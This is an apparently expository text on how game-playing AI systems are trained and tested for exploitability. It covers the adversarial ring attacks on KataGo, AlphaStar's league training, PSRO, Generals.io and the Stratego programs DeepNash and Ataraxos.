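An equilibrium strategy must hold up against every possible opponent, but self-play tests a strategy only against itself. Suppose a network wrongly evaluates ring-shaped groups as safe. In self-play, both sides share this error, so neither protects its own rings or attacks the other's. The error rarely causes a loss, so training gets almost no signal to correct it. An outside opponent who attacks rings can then steer the game into positions the network misjudges.

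Freihaut and colleagues showed the same gap in learning from recordings with a three-state game. Anderson and colleagues' remedy, a list of expert strategies to guard against, would not have been enough for KataGo. Its developers could not have listed the ring attack in 2019 because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, their adversary was the first to exploit that weakness, even though professionals and amateurs had used KataGo heavily for years.

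Tree search doesn't remove this weakness, because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the capture is many moves away and the network gives the moves leading to it a low probability, most visits go to other moves, where the network still evaluates the ring as safe.

Part of the evidence that self-play causes the vulnerability to ring attacks comes from ruling out other explanations. The attacks also work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which probably all share KataGo's general design. The vision transformer is vulnerable too, so the convolutional network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem, or that neural networks in general are the cause.

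The defended versions of KataGo had trained on many ring positions and still lost to slightly different ones, so lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation either. They lost because they generalised poorly from the examples they had, whereas human novices learn the defence from a short explanation.

Other training methods might do better. Wang and colleagues point to training against a varied population that includes exploiter agents, as the StarCraft program AlphaStar did, and to the regularised method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, which aims directly for equilibrium. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to equilibrium, but they require a best response at each step, which nobody can compute for Go.

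### A professional's series win in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo in a match in Seoul, losing the first game and winning the next two, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (5 September 2026). The article wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine and others had beaten it with ring attacks years earlier.

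The match terms favored Shin. He placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts this head start at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. Shin also had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

In the first game Shin counterattacked early and lost decisively, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. In the second, Shin tried to preserve the 18.5-point head start by opening with a long, known sequence of moves that settles a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. This worked until the middle of the game, when KataGo attacked and Shin came close to losing, but Shin won by 4.5 points. In the third game Shin again avoided fights and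 held territory, launched a single well-prepared attack at move 80, and won by 11.5 points. KataGo therefore made up about 14 points of the head start in the second game and about 7 in the third.

These wins are weak evidence that KataGo is exploitable. If both sides play perfectly, Black almost certainly wins with a two-stone head start, so even an equilibrium strategy would lose as White to an opponent who made few enough mistakes. Shin still had to play accurately for hours, because errors could lose him a winning position, as they did in the first game. After the match, he said that beating AI on even terms is impossible at present.

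Pelrine, a far weaker player than Shin, beat KataGo even when it started with nine extra stones, an overwhelming advantage. This handicap was much larger than the advantage that the rules had granted Shin, who protected his with sound play. Pelrine overcame it by exploiting a flaw in KataGo's strategy.

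## StarCraft: strategies that beat one another in a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always trains against its latest self goes in a circle, as the runner and the guard did when they took turns switching to a best response. If it starts by playing only rock, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, every version has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

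The video game StarCraft II has many non-transitive strategies, which beat one another in a circle. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top human league in 2019 after training against a large population of opponents.

### Training against old strategies

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new strategy is a best response to a uniform mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock and breaks ties by switching moves plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, then rock three times, and so on. The agent keeps cycling, but the mixture of its past moves approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors. After 30 steps the mixture contains 10 rocks, 11 papers and 9 scissors, and its exploitability is 1/30.

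A uniform mixture gives as much weight to a useless early strategy as to a strong recent one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the weights by solving a game. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored strategies against one another and record the average result of each pairing in a table.
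2. Treat the table as a matrix game, where each row or column is a complete strategy, and compute an equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a new strategy as a best response to opponents drawn from this mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the store and go back to step 1.

Two rounds are enough to solve rock-paper-scissors.

| | Stored strategies | Equilibrium mixture among them | Best response to that mixture |
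|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| After round 1 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| After round 2 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains |

After the same two rounds, the agent that trains only against its latest self always plays scissors. But PSRO had to store every strategy in the game to reach its result, and Lanctot and colleagues note that it can need every strategy in larger games too. The method is practical only if a few strategies are enough.

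Step 2 can use other mixtures. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy makes training go in circles again, and equal weights give fictitious play. The equilibrium mixture gives the "double oracle" method of 2003, but a strategy trained against it learns nothing about parts of the game that the mixture never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored strategy a minimum probability.

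Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a neural-network version of fictitious play in Leduc poker, a six-card poker game. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at the start, but fictitious play's ended lower. They attribute this to how the two methods randomise. PSRO picks one stored strategy before the game and uses it throughout, whereas fictitious play learns an average strategy that can randomise accurately late in a hand. PSRO did better against a set of fixed opponents.

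They also measured how much agents overfit to their training opponents, using a laser-tag game that is not zero-sum because a tagged player loses no points. When they paired independent learners from separate but identical training runs, the average score was 34% to 72% lower than for learners that had trained together, depending on the map. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drop was 5.5% to 15%.

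*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a recent variant of the method, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate the strategies as code.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and a player who loses all their buildings loses the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar learned to play it. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with about 10^26 possible choices at each step. Players see only what their own units can see, so AlphaStar's policy uses the whole history of its observations.

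AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but learning that way is very hard in StarCraft. A policy that fights well with ground units plays worse when it first uses aircraft, because using them well takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps. AlphaStar therefore began by learning to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. After this training, it ranked above 84% of human players.

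Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for winning. Training also kept its play varied by penalizing it for moving away from the human-like policy and, in some games, rewarding it for following a build order taken from a human game.

Its opponents came from a league of twelve agents in training and a growing stock of frozen copies of them. The agents had three different roles:

- **Main agents** were the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with, one for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg). They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against the whole stock. The other 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
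- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that was losing too often practised against older copies first. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a copy joined the stock and the exploiter went back to the human-trained starting point.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, trained against the whole stock to find weaknesses that all its players shared. After adding a copy of itself, a league exploiter had a 25% chance of starting again from the human-trained policy.

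An exploiter has to find a weakness that the main agents can learn to fix by training against the exploiter, but it doesn't need to be a good all-round player.

Main agents chose opponents from the stored players by a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. If an agent beats a stored player with probability w, it picks that player with probability proportional to (1 − w)^p, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. For example, if an agent beats each of 899 stored players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time, it plays the exploiter in about 26% of games with p = 2, compared with one game in 900 if it chose uniformly. Struggling agents used w(1 − w) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength.

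Vinyals and colleagues relate the league to PSRO, but the league uses win rates directly instead of solving its table of results for an equilibrium. It therefore isn't guaranteed to reach one.

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and the league produced almost 900 frozen players. The finished AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking service. It saw the map through a limited camera view, as human players do, and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. This placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues. An earlier version had won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018, but without the limited camera and with looser speed limits.

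Vinyals and colleagues point out that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Opponents who didn't know they were facing it had little chance to study its habits.

### What the league added to self-play

Vinyals and colleagues retrained simpler versions of AlphaStar to see which parts mattered. These tests used one map, Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion training steps. The first set had only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

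| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was rated almost as high as the mixed method and much higher than fictitious self-play. Its weakness was forgetting, since some earlier version of the agent could usually win more than half of its games against the current one.

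The second set added exploiters to the mixed method. The last column shows the strength of the league as a whole, measured by playing an equilibrium mixture of its members against another league's equilibrium mixture.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Strength of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

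Exploiters added 284 rating points in total. But the opponents used for the ratings included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, so the test favoured agents that had practised against exploiters.

Human data made a much bigger difference than the league. Without human data, the agent reached a rating of 149, below the game's easiest built-in opponent at 418. Using it in every way described above raised the rating by almost 1,400 points, so the league was improving on a strong and varied starting point.

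Vinyals and colleagues also counted the three-player cycles in the full league, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents nearly always beat older ones.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Cycles might be rare among the strongest players in games generally. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that the strategies of games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in circles. The top is narrow at both ends because few strategies beat almost everything and few lose to almost everything. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another.

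"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then 2^n strategies can each signal their own number, read the opponent's, and win or lose on purpose according to a fixed table. The table can make strategy 2 beat strategy 1, strategy 3 beat strategy 2, and so on, with strategy 1 beating the last. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

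Nobody would play these strategies, and the proof doesn't show whether cycles become rare near the top. To test that, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each of several small games, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The players were search programs of different depths, some of them programmed to lose. The researchers found the equilibrium mixture among the players, set aside every player in it as one cluster, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster means that many strategies must be mixed to avoid exploitation. The clusters were largest at middling strength and small at both ends. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in real-world chess by counting cycles of three.

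Games designed for theory can be different. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents an agent needs to train against. They started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. An agent that starts at a higher skill level, for instance by imitating humans, should need a smaller population because fewer strategies beat one another in a circle at that level.

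The evidence for large games is weaker. The StarCraft data came from AlphaStar's own league, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the data reflect the shape of that league more than the shape of StarCraft. The early agents are at the narrow bottom partly because all the later ones trained to beat them. In full-size Go, the ring attack on KataGo is a counterexample, and a sample of search programs on a 4 × 4 board could hardly have revealed it.

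### Fighting games: populations that were still easy to beat

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on classic fighting games, with most results from *Street Fighter II*. Both players control the same character, Ryu, and the agents see only the screen. All the methods were built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The agents in the population methods started from a policy already trained against the hardest built-in opponent.

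Li and colleagues then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new PPO agent to beat it. If the frozen agent played an equilibrium strategy, this exploiter would win half its games. The table gives separate figures for the agents on the left and right of the screen.

| Method | Population? | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
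| Independent learners | No | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learners at two speeds | No | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | Yes | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | Yes | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League, as in AlphaStar | Yes | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent | – | – | 1,395 / 1,541 | – |

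PSRO and the league produced the highest ratings, but the league used about 14 times as many steps as the independent learners. Li and colleagues stopped training the independent learners when their ratings levelled off, so more steps might not have raised them.

The exploiters won at least 88% of the time against every method, which is an exploitability of at least 0.76 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The differences between methods were mostly about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so there is little sign that populations made the agents harder to exploit. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks.

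These results are consistent with the spinning-top hypothesis. The best agents were roughly level with the built-in opponent, which probably puts them at the middle skill levels, where the hypothesis predicts many cycles. But the league didn't improve beyond those levels, even with hundreds of millions of steps.

### Generals.io: plain self-play reaches first place

The strongest evidence against the need for a population comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game played on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Each player starts with one general, raises armies by holding territory, and wins by capturing the other general. Both players move simultaneously every half second and see only their own cells and adjacent ones.

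In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka (2026) first trained an agent to imitate 16,320 human games and then trained it by self-play. This left it with a very aggressive style that good defenders could beat. Straka then added rewards for holding more land, armies and castles than the opponent, and a pool of three past versions to play against. These changes moved the agent from the top 100 players to the top 25, and Straka thinks the rewards probably accounted for most of the gain.

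The second agent used none of this. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it with PPO in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. It started from random play, played only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. The two generals were a few cells apart at first, because random players almost never find a distant general, and the distance grew as the agent improved. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

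The agent came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ranking. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games in that time, and its record against the two highest-rated humans was 189–67 and 32–18. Straka writes that other developers have since built on the published code and that the agent was in second place at the time of writing.

Averaging the network's parameters gave the agent some of the benefit of a population. The version that played online used a running average over roughly the last thousand updates. From the 4,000th update onwards, this averaged network was stronger than the latest one, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains the ability to play against opponents that the latest network no longer faces.

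The agent began from random play and got past the middle levels of skill without a large population, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that weak starting players need one. Straka suggests that PPO closely resembles magnetic mirror descent, which provably converges to a quantal response equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. PPO's limit on each update and its bonus for random play would then counter the cycling. The two methods are not identical, so this explanation doesn't prove that PPO must converge. Straka also cites a study by Rudolph and colleagues of more than 7,000 training runs, in which methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did not outperform plain ones such as PPO in games with imperfect information.

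Straka and colleagues tested the agent against people and existing programs, but did not report training an exploiter against it. A trained opponent beat KataGo even though KataGo was far stronger than any human. The Generals.io result shows that plain self-play can reach the top of a ranking in a game with hidden information, but the agent's distance from equilibrium is unknown.

AlphaStar's league used 384 TPUs for 44 days, or about 17,000 chip-days, while the Generals.io agent used 28 chip-days on newer, faster chips. The Generals.io project needed less compute because it trained one agent instead of twelve and because its simulator runs on the graphics processor, where it can play more than 40 million turns a second. Its agent still trained on 260 billion steps, while each AlphaStar agent processed about 190 billion at the reported speed of 50,000 a second. The FightLadder league had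 about 650 million steps per side, some 400 times fewer than the Generals.io agent, so its agents may have been easy to exploit partly because they had too little practice.

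## Stratego: equilibrium play with hidden pieces

In the board game Stratego, both players can see where every piece stands but not what the opponent's pieces are, whereas StarCraft and Generals.io hide most of the map. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10 × 10 board, which has two lakes that no piece can enter. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an opposing piece, the players reveal both ranks and the lower piece leaves the board, or both do if the ranks are equal. Bombs cannot move, but they beat every attacker except a Miner. The weak Spy captures the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece, if the Spy attacks first. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

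Each Stratego player can set up the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash, estimates that Stratego's game tree, which covers every possible course of play, has about 10^535 nodes, compared with 10^360 for Go and 10^164 for hold'em.

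### Why a position cannot be solved on its own

Neither Shapley's method nor AlphaZero's search carries over directly to games with hidden information. A small bluffing game shows why.

Suppose a player has a hidden piece that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The player can hold it back, which is worth 0, or advance it towards an opposing piece. If it advances, the opponent can retreat, which gives the player 1, or attack, which gives the player 2 if the piece is strong and −2 if it is weak. A strong piece should always advance. The table shows what the player can expect from different ways of handling a weak one.

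| How often a weak piece advances | Opponent's best reply | Player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Retreat | 1/2 |
| One time in three | Either | 2/3 |
| Always | Attack | 0 |

In equilibrium, the player bluffs one time in three and the opponent retreats two times in three. A bluff then gains 1 twice for every time it loses 2, so its average payoff is zero. Bluffing still helps the player because it forces the opponent to attack some of the time, and the opponent loses 2 whenever the attacked piece is strong.

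The opponent's best reply depends on how likely the piece is to be strong. After an advance, that probability is 1 if the player never bluffs, 3/4 if the player bluffs one time in three, and 1/2 if the player always bluffs. The board looks the same in all three cases. An opponent who analysed only this position and assumed that strong and weak were still equally likely would always attack. Against that opponent, a player who never bluffed would earn 1 on average, more than the equilibrium payoff.

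Searching ahead has a related problem. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses count double when either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose a program for the first player looks one move ahead and values each resulting position by assuming the opponent plays these probabilities. Rock, paper and scissors all have a value of 0, so the program has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to playing rock every time. But an opponent who noticed that it always played rock would switch to paper.

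The strongest poker programs handle both problems by assigning a probability to every hand each player might hold. This takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so it works for 1,326 poker hands but not for 10^33 arrangements of Stratego pieces.

### Regularised Nash Dynamics

DeepNash doesn't search at all. Its neural network chooses each move directly from what the player has observed, without explicitly modelling the opponent's hidden pieces, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*. The network learned entirely from self-play, using a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD). The method needs a reference strategy for each player, which can be any strategy that gives every action some probability, and repeats three steps:

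1. Change the rewards. When a player takes action a, which has probability π(a) in the current strategy and ref(a) in the reference strategy, subtract η · ln(π(a)/ref(a)) from that player's reward and add the same amount to the opponent's. The number η sets the strength of this penalty. The changed game is still zero-sum.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their strategies settle.
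3. Make the settled strategies the new references and return to step 1.

Like the earlier regularisation for uncoupled learners, the penalty stops play from circling but shifts the equilibrium. Uncoupled learners have to shrink their regularisation towards zero, whereas R-NaD can keep η constant because it moves the reference instead. If play settles on the reference strategy itself, the logarithm is zero, so the penalty has no effect and the strategy must be an equilibrium of the original game.

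The runner's game illustrates this. If future play is counted at its true value, then in a single round Dash gives the runner 0 against Block and 1 against Watch, while Wait gives 1 against Block and 0.5 against Watch. In the changed game, the probability of each action a settles at a value proportional to ref(a) · exp(r(a)/η), where r(a) is the action's average payoff against the other player's settled strategy. The table uses η = 0.2 and starts from reference strategies that give each action probability 1/2.

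| Reference updates | Runner's chance of dashing | Guard's chance of blocking | Duality gap of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.349 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.318 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.341 | 0.331 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.004 |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

After one update, the guard still blocks much too often because the reference pulls towards a 50/50 split. Later updates spiral in to the equilibrium. In Stratego, a neural network only approximates step 2, so the strategy it learns may still be some distance from equilibrium.

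### DeepNash's results

DeepNash won at least 97.1% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. Its lowest win rate came in 800 games against Demon of Ignorance. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 games (84%) against people on the online platform Gravon and ranked third there, both for the year and of all time.

DeepNash bluffed without being programmed to. In one game, it used a Scout, a weak piece whose rank the opponent didn't know, to chase a Colonel. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal and lost a Spy trying to ambush it. DeepNash also gave up material for information. In another game, it lost a Major and a Colonel early but found out where the opponent's Marshal, General, a Colonel and two Majors were. Although it was behind in material, its network estimated a 70% chance of winning, and it won.

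Perolat and colleagues present DeepNash's Gravon ranking as a sign that it is hard to exploit, but the attacks on KataGo showed that a highly ranked program can still be exploitable. The Gravon opponents were also a weak test. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left the platform by the time DeepNash played there, and that its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

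In a demonstration against visitors at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. But it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch player with four world titles.

### Ataraxos

In the paper that makes these criticisms, Sokota and colleagues introduced Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, and Российская газета covered the result in *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos has three main parts.

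The first is self-play training, which starts from random play. One network arranges the 40 pieces, and another chooses the moves. The two learn together, since the arrangements supply the starting positions and the results of the games show which arrangements work. As in R-NaD, a penalty keeps the strategies from becoming too predictable. For moves, the penalty is measured against a strategy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. This reference strategy stays fixed, and the penalty and the size of each strategy update shrink instead as training goes on.

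Sokota and colleagues consider their main innovation to be coordinating the size of changes to the strategy with the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty makes large changes safe because it damps the cycles they would otherwise cause. A weaker penalty damps them less, so the changes have to be smaller. When the researchers weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the program never reached its potential.

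The second part is a belief network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. It trained on positions from the finished program's games against itself, where the true ranks are available, and it predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account. The third part is a search before every move:

1. The belief network generates possible sets of hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
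2. For each move under consideration, the move network plays both sides from these positions, up to 40 moves ahead.
3. The network estimates the value of the positions this leads to, and the average becomes the estimated value of the move.
4. The program makes one more training-style update to its strategy, for this decision only, and draws its move from the result.

The last step is what keeps the search from failing as it did in rock-paper-scissors. The program does not simply choose the move with the highest estimate. One penalty holds the updated strategy close to the move network's own strategy, and a weaker one pulls it towards the random reference. Together, these give every move a probability proportional to

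[net(a)^λ · ref(a)^α · exp(q(a))]^(1/(λ + α))

where net(a) is the move's probability in the network's strategy, ref(a) is its probability in the reference, and q(a) is its estimated value. In the match against Niemeijer, λ was 0.02 and α was 0.002. If two moves are equally likely in both the network's strategy and the reference, and one has an estimated value 0.02 higher, it becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other. With λ = 0 it would be about 22,000 times as likely, so the program would play it practically every time, even if the difference came from an error in the estimates.

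Ataraxos needed far less computation than DeepNash.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |

DeepNash's training cost is a rough estimate because its training time comes from one developer's recollection. Ataraxos cost less to train partly because its custom simulator runs on the graphics processor, and partly because it learned more from each game.

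### Which parts mattered most

Sokota and colleagues changed the search settings one at a time and measured the program's Elo rating to find out what made the search work. The time is for one H100 processor.

| Search before each move | Elo rating | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (move network only) | 2,095 | 0.004 |
| Full search, as in the match | 2,218 | 1.26 |
| 10 moves ahead and 200 simulated continuations, instead of 40 and 1,000 | 2,169 | 0.26 |
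| Full search, with a belief that assumes the opponent plays at random | 2,148 | 1.07 |
| Full search, without the penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 1,733 | 1.26 |

The penalty for deviating from the network's strategy mattered most by far. Without the penalty, the program played much worse with search than without it. The simulated opponent is always a copy of Ataraxos, so a search without the penalty finds moves that exploit quirks of Ataraxos's network and fail against other opponents.

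The learned belief network was less important. Replacing it with the belief for a random opponent lowered performance by about 70 points, and the margins of error for the two versions overlap slightly. Search with this crude belief was still better than no search. A learned belief might also mislead the program against a human, who arranges and moves pieces differently from Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training to help it handle unfamiliar positions.

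Performance suffered when the penalty or the update size stayed constant throughout training. Fixing the arrangements of pieces at random hurt it more. The move network then adapted to arrangements that no sensible opponent would use, and its rating improved much less during training.

Ataraxos also discards most of its training data, learning only from moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected. This made each training round about 2.5 times as fast and also made the program stronger, which Sokota and colleagues cannot fully explain. Straka and colleagues used the same filter for their Generals.io agent and halved the computation per training round. All of these tests kept the full system's other settings, so they may exaggerate how much each part matters, since a version designed from the start without a given part might have done better.

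Games against people suggest that most of the program's strength came from self-play training. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the move network alone won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Its closest series was against the top-ranked Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. Niemeijer then played another 50 games against the version with search and lost 14–31 with 5 draws. By then he had learned something about the program's habits, since both versions used the same arrangements and played similarly.

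### The match against Niemeijer

In the main test, Ataraxos played Niemeijer in 20 games of full Stratego over three weeks, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* publicly archives the games. If draws count as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%, an unprecedented margin among top players, whose results against one another are usually close. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against visitors at the 2025 world championship.

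Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Niemeijer's knowledge also makes the match a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's games on Gravon or AlphaStar's on Battle.net, where the opponents did not know what they were playing.

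With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game, below the game's value of 0 for players who alternate sides. The match showed no weakness, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on how much a better-prepared opponent, such as a program trained against a frozen copy of the agent, could win.

Weaknesses may also be harder for a person to find in Stratego than in Go. KataGo repeatedly misjudged the same kind of position, whereas a Stratego program's mistake might be to bluff slightly too often in certain situations. A player could need hundreds of games to notice that, because the ranks of many pieces stay hidden and luck decides some games. Ataraxos also drew a new arrangement for every game, surrounding its Flag with Bombs about two times in three and placing the Flag on a random side of the board.

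Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash and offered to build whatever the match required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The comparison therefore rests on the programs' results against people, including those from two championship demonstrations. DeepNash won 68% of its games at the 2023 demonstration, and Ataraxos won 95% at the 2025 one, against different visitors. Both programs beat the older Stratego programs almost every time, so those results don't show which is stronger.

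### Measuring exploitability in smaller games

In smaller games with hidden information, researchers can compute exploitability exactly, which allows a fair comparison of training methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did this for five games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, which Straka cites to explain the Generals.io result. They compared ordinary policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, with three families of methods designed for games. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. Two of the three families build on fictitious play and double oracle, described in the previous section. The third builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker that tracks how much better each alternative would have done at every decision and shifts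 towards those with the best records.

None of the specialised families outperformed the ordinary methods. Researchers had developed many of these families because they believed that plain self-play fails when information is hidden. However, four of Ataraxos's six developers also worked on the comparison, and Ataraxos uses a kind of method that did well in it.

The comparison only ranks the methods, and the best of them may still be exploitable, as the PPO agents in FightLadder were. Exploitability in the five games is also weak evidence of exploitability in a game as large as Stratego, where training covers a far smaller share of the possible positions.

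Ordinary policy-gradient methods now have some theoretical support too. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches an equilibrium of a regularised game with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that at least one strategy from the training run comes close to that equilibrium, a weaker guarantee than last-iterate convergence.

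R-NaD is a policy-gradient method with a changed reward, so the comparison is not evidence against DeepNash's approach. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) provides evidence that R-NaD can stop well short of equilibrium. It added search to a trained strategy in games where more than 10^18 hidden states can be consistent with what both players know, and the resulting program won up to 80% of its games against R-NaD. If there were no draws and the players took each side equally often, the R-NaD strategy's exploitability in the game with the 80% win rate was at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1.

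## Hide-and-seek and simulated wrestling: behaviour that competition produces

People knew that Go, StarCraft and Stratego were rich in strategy before programs learned to play them. Other researchers study which skills appear in much simpler contests, such as pushing an opponent out of a ring, when the main reward is for winning. The players have simulated bodies, so they must learn to stand and move as well as outwit each other.

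### Sumo, penalty kicks and blocking

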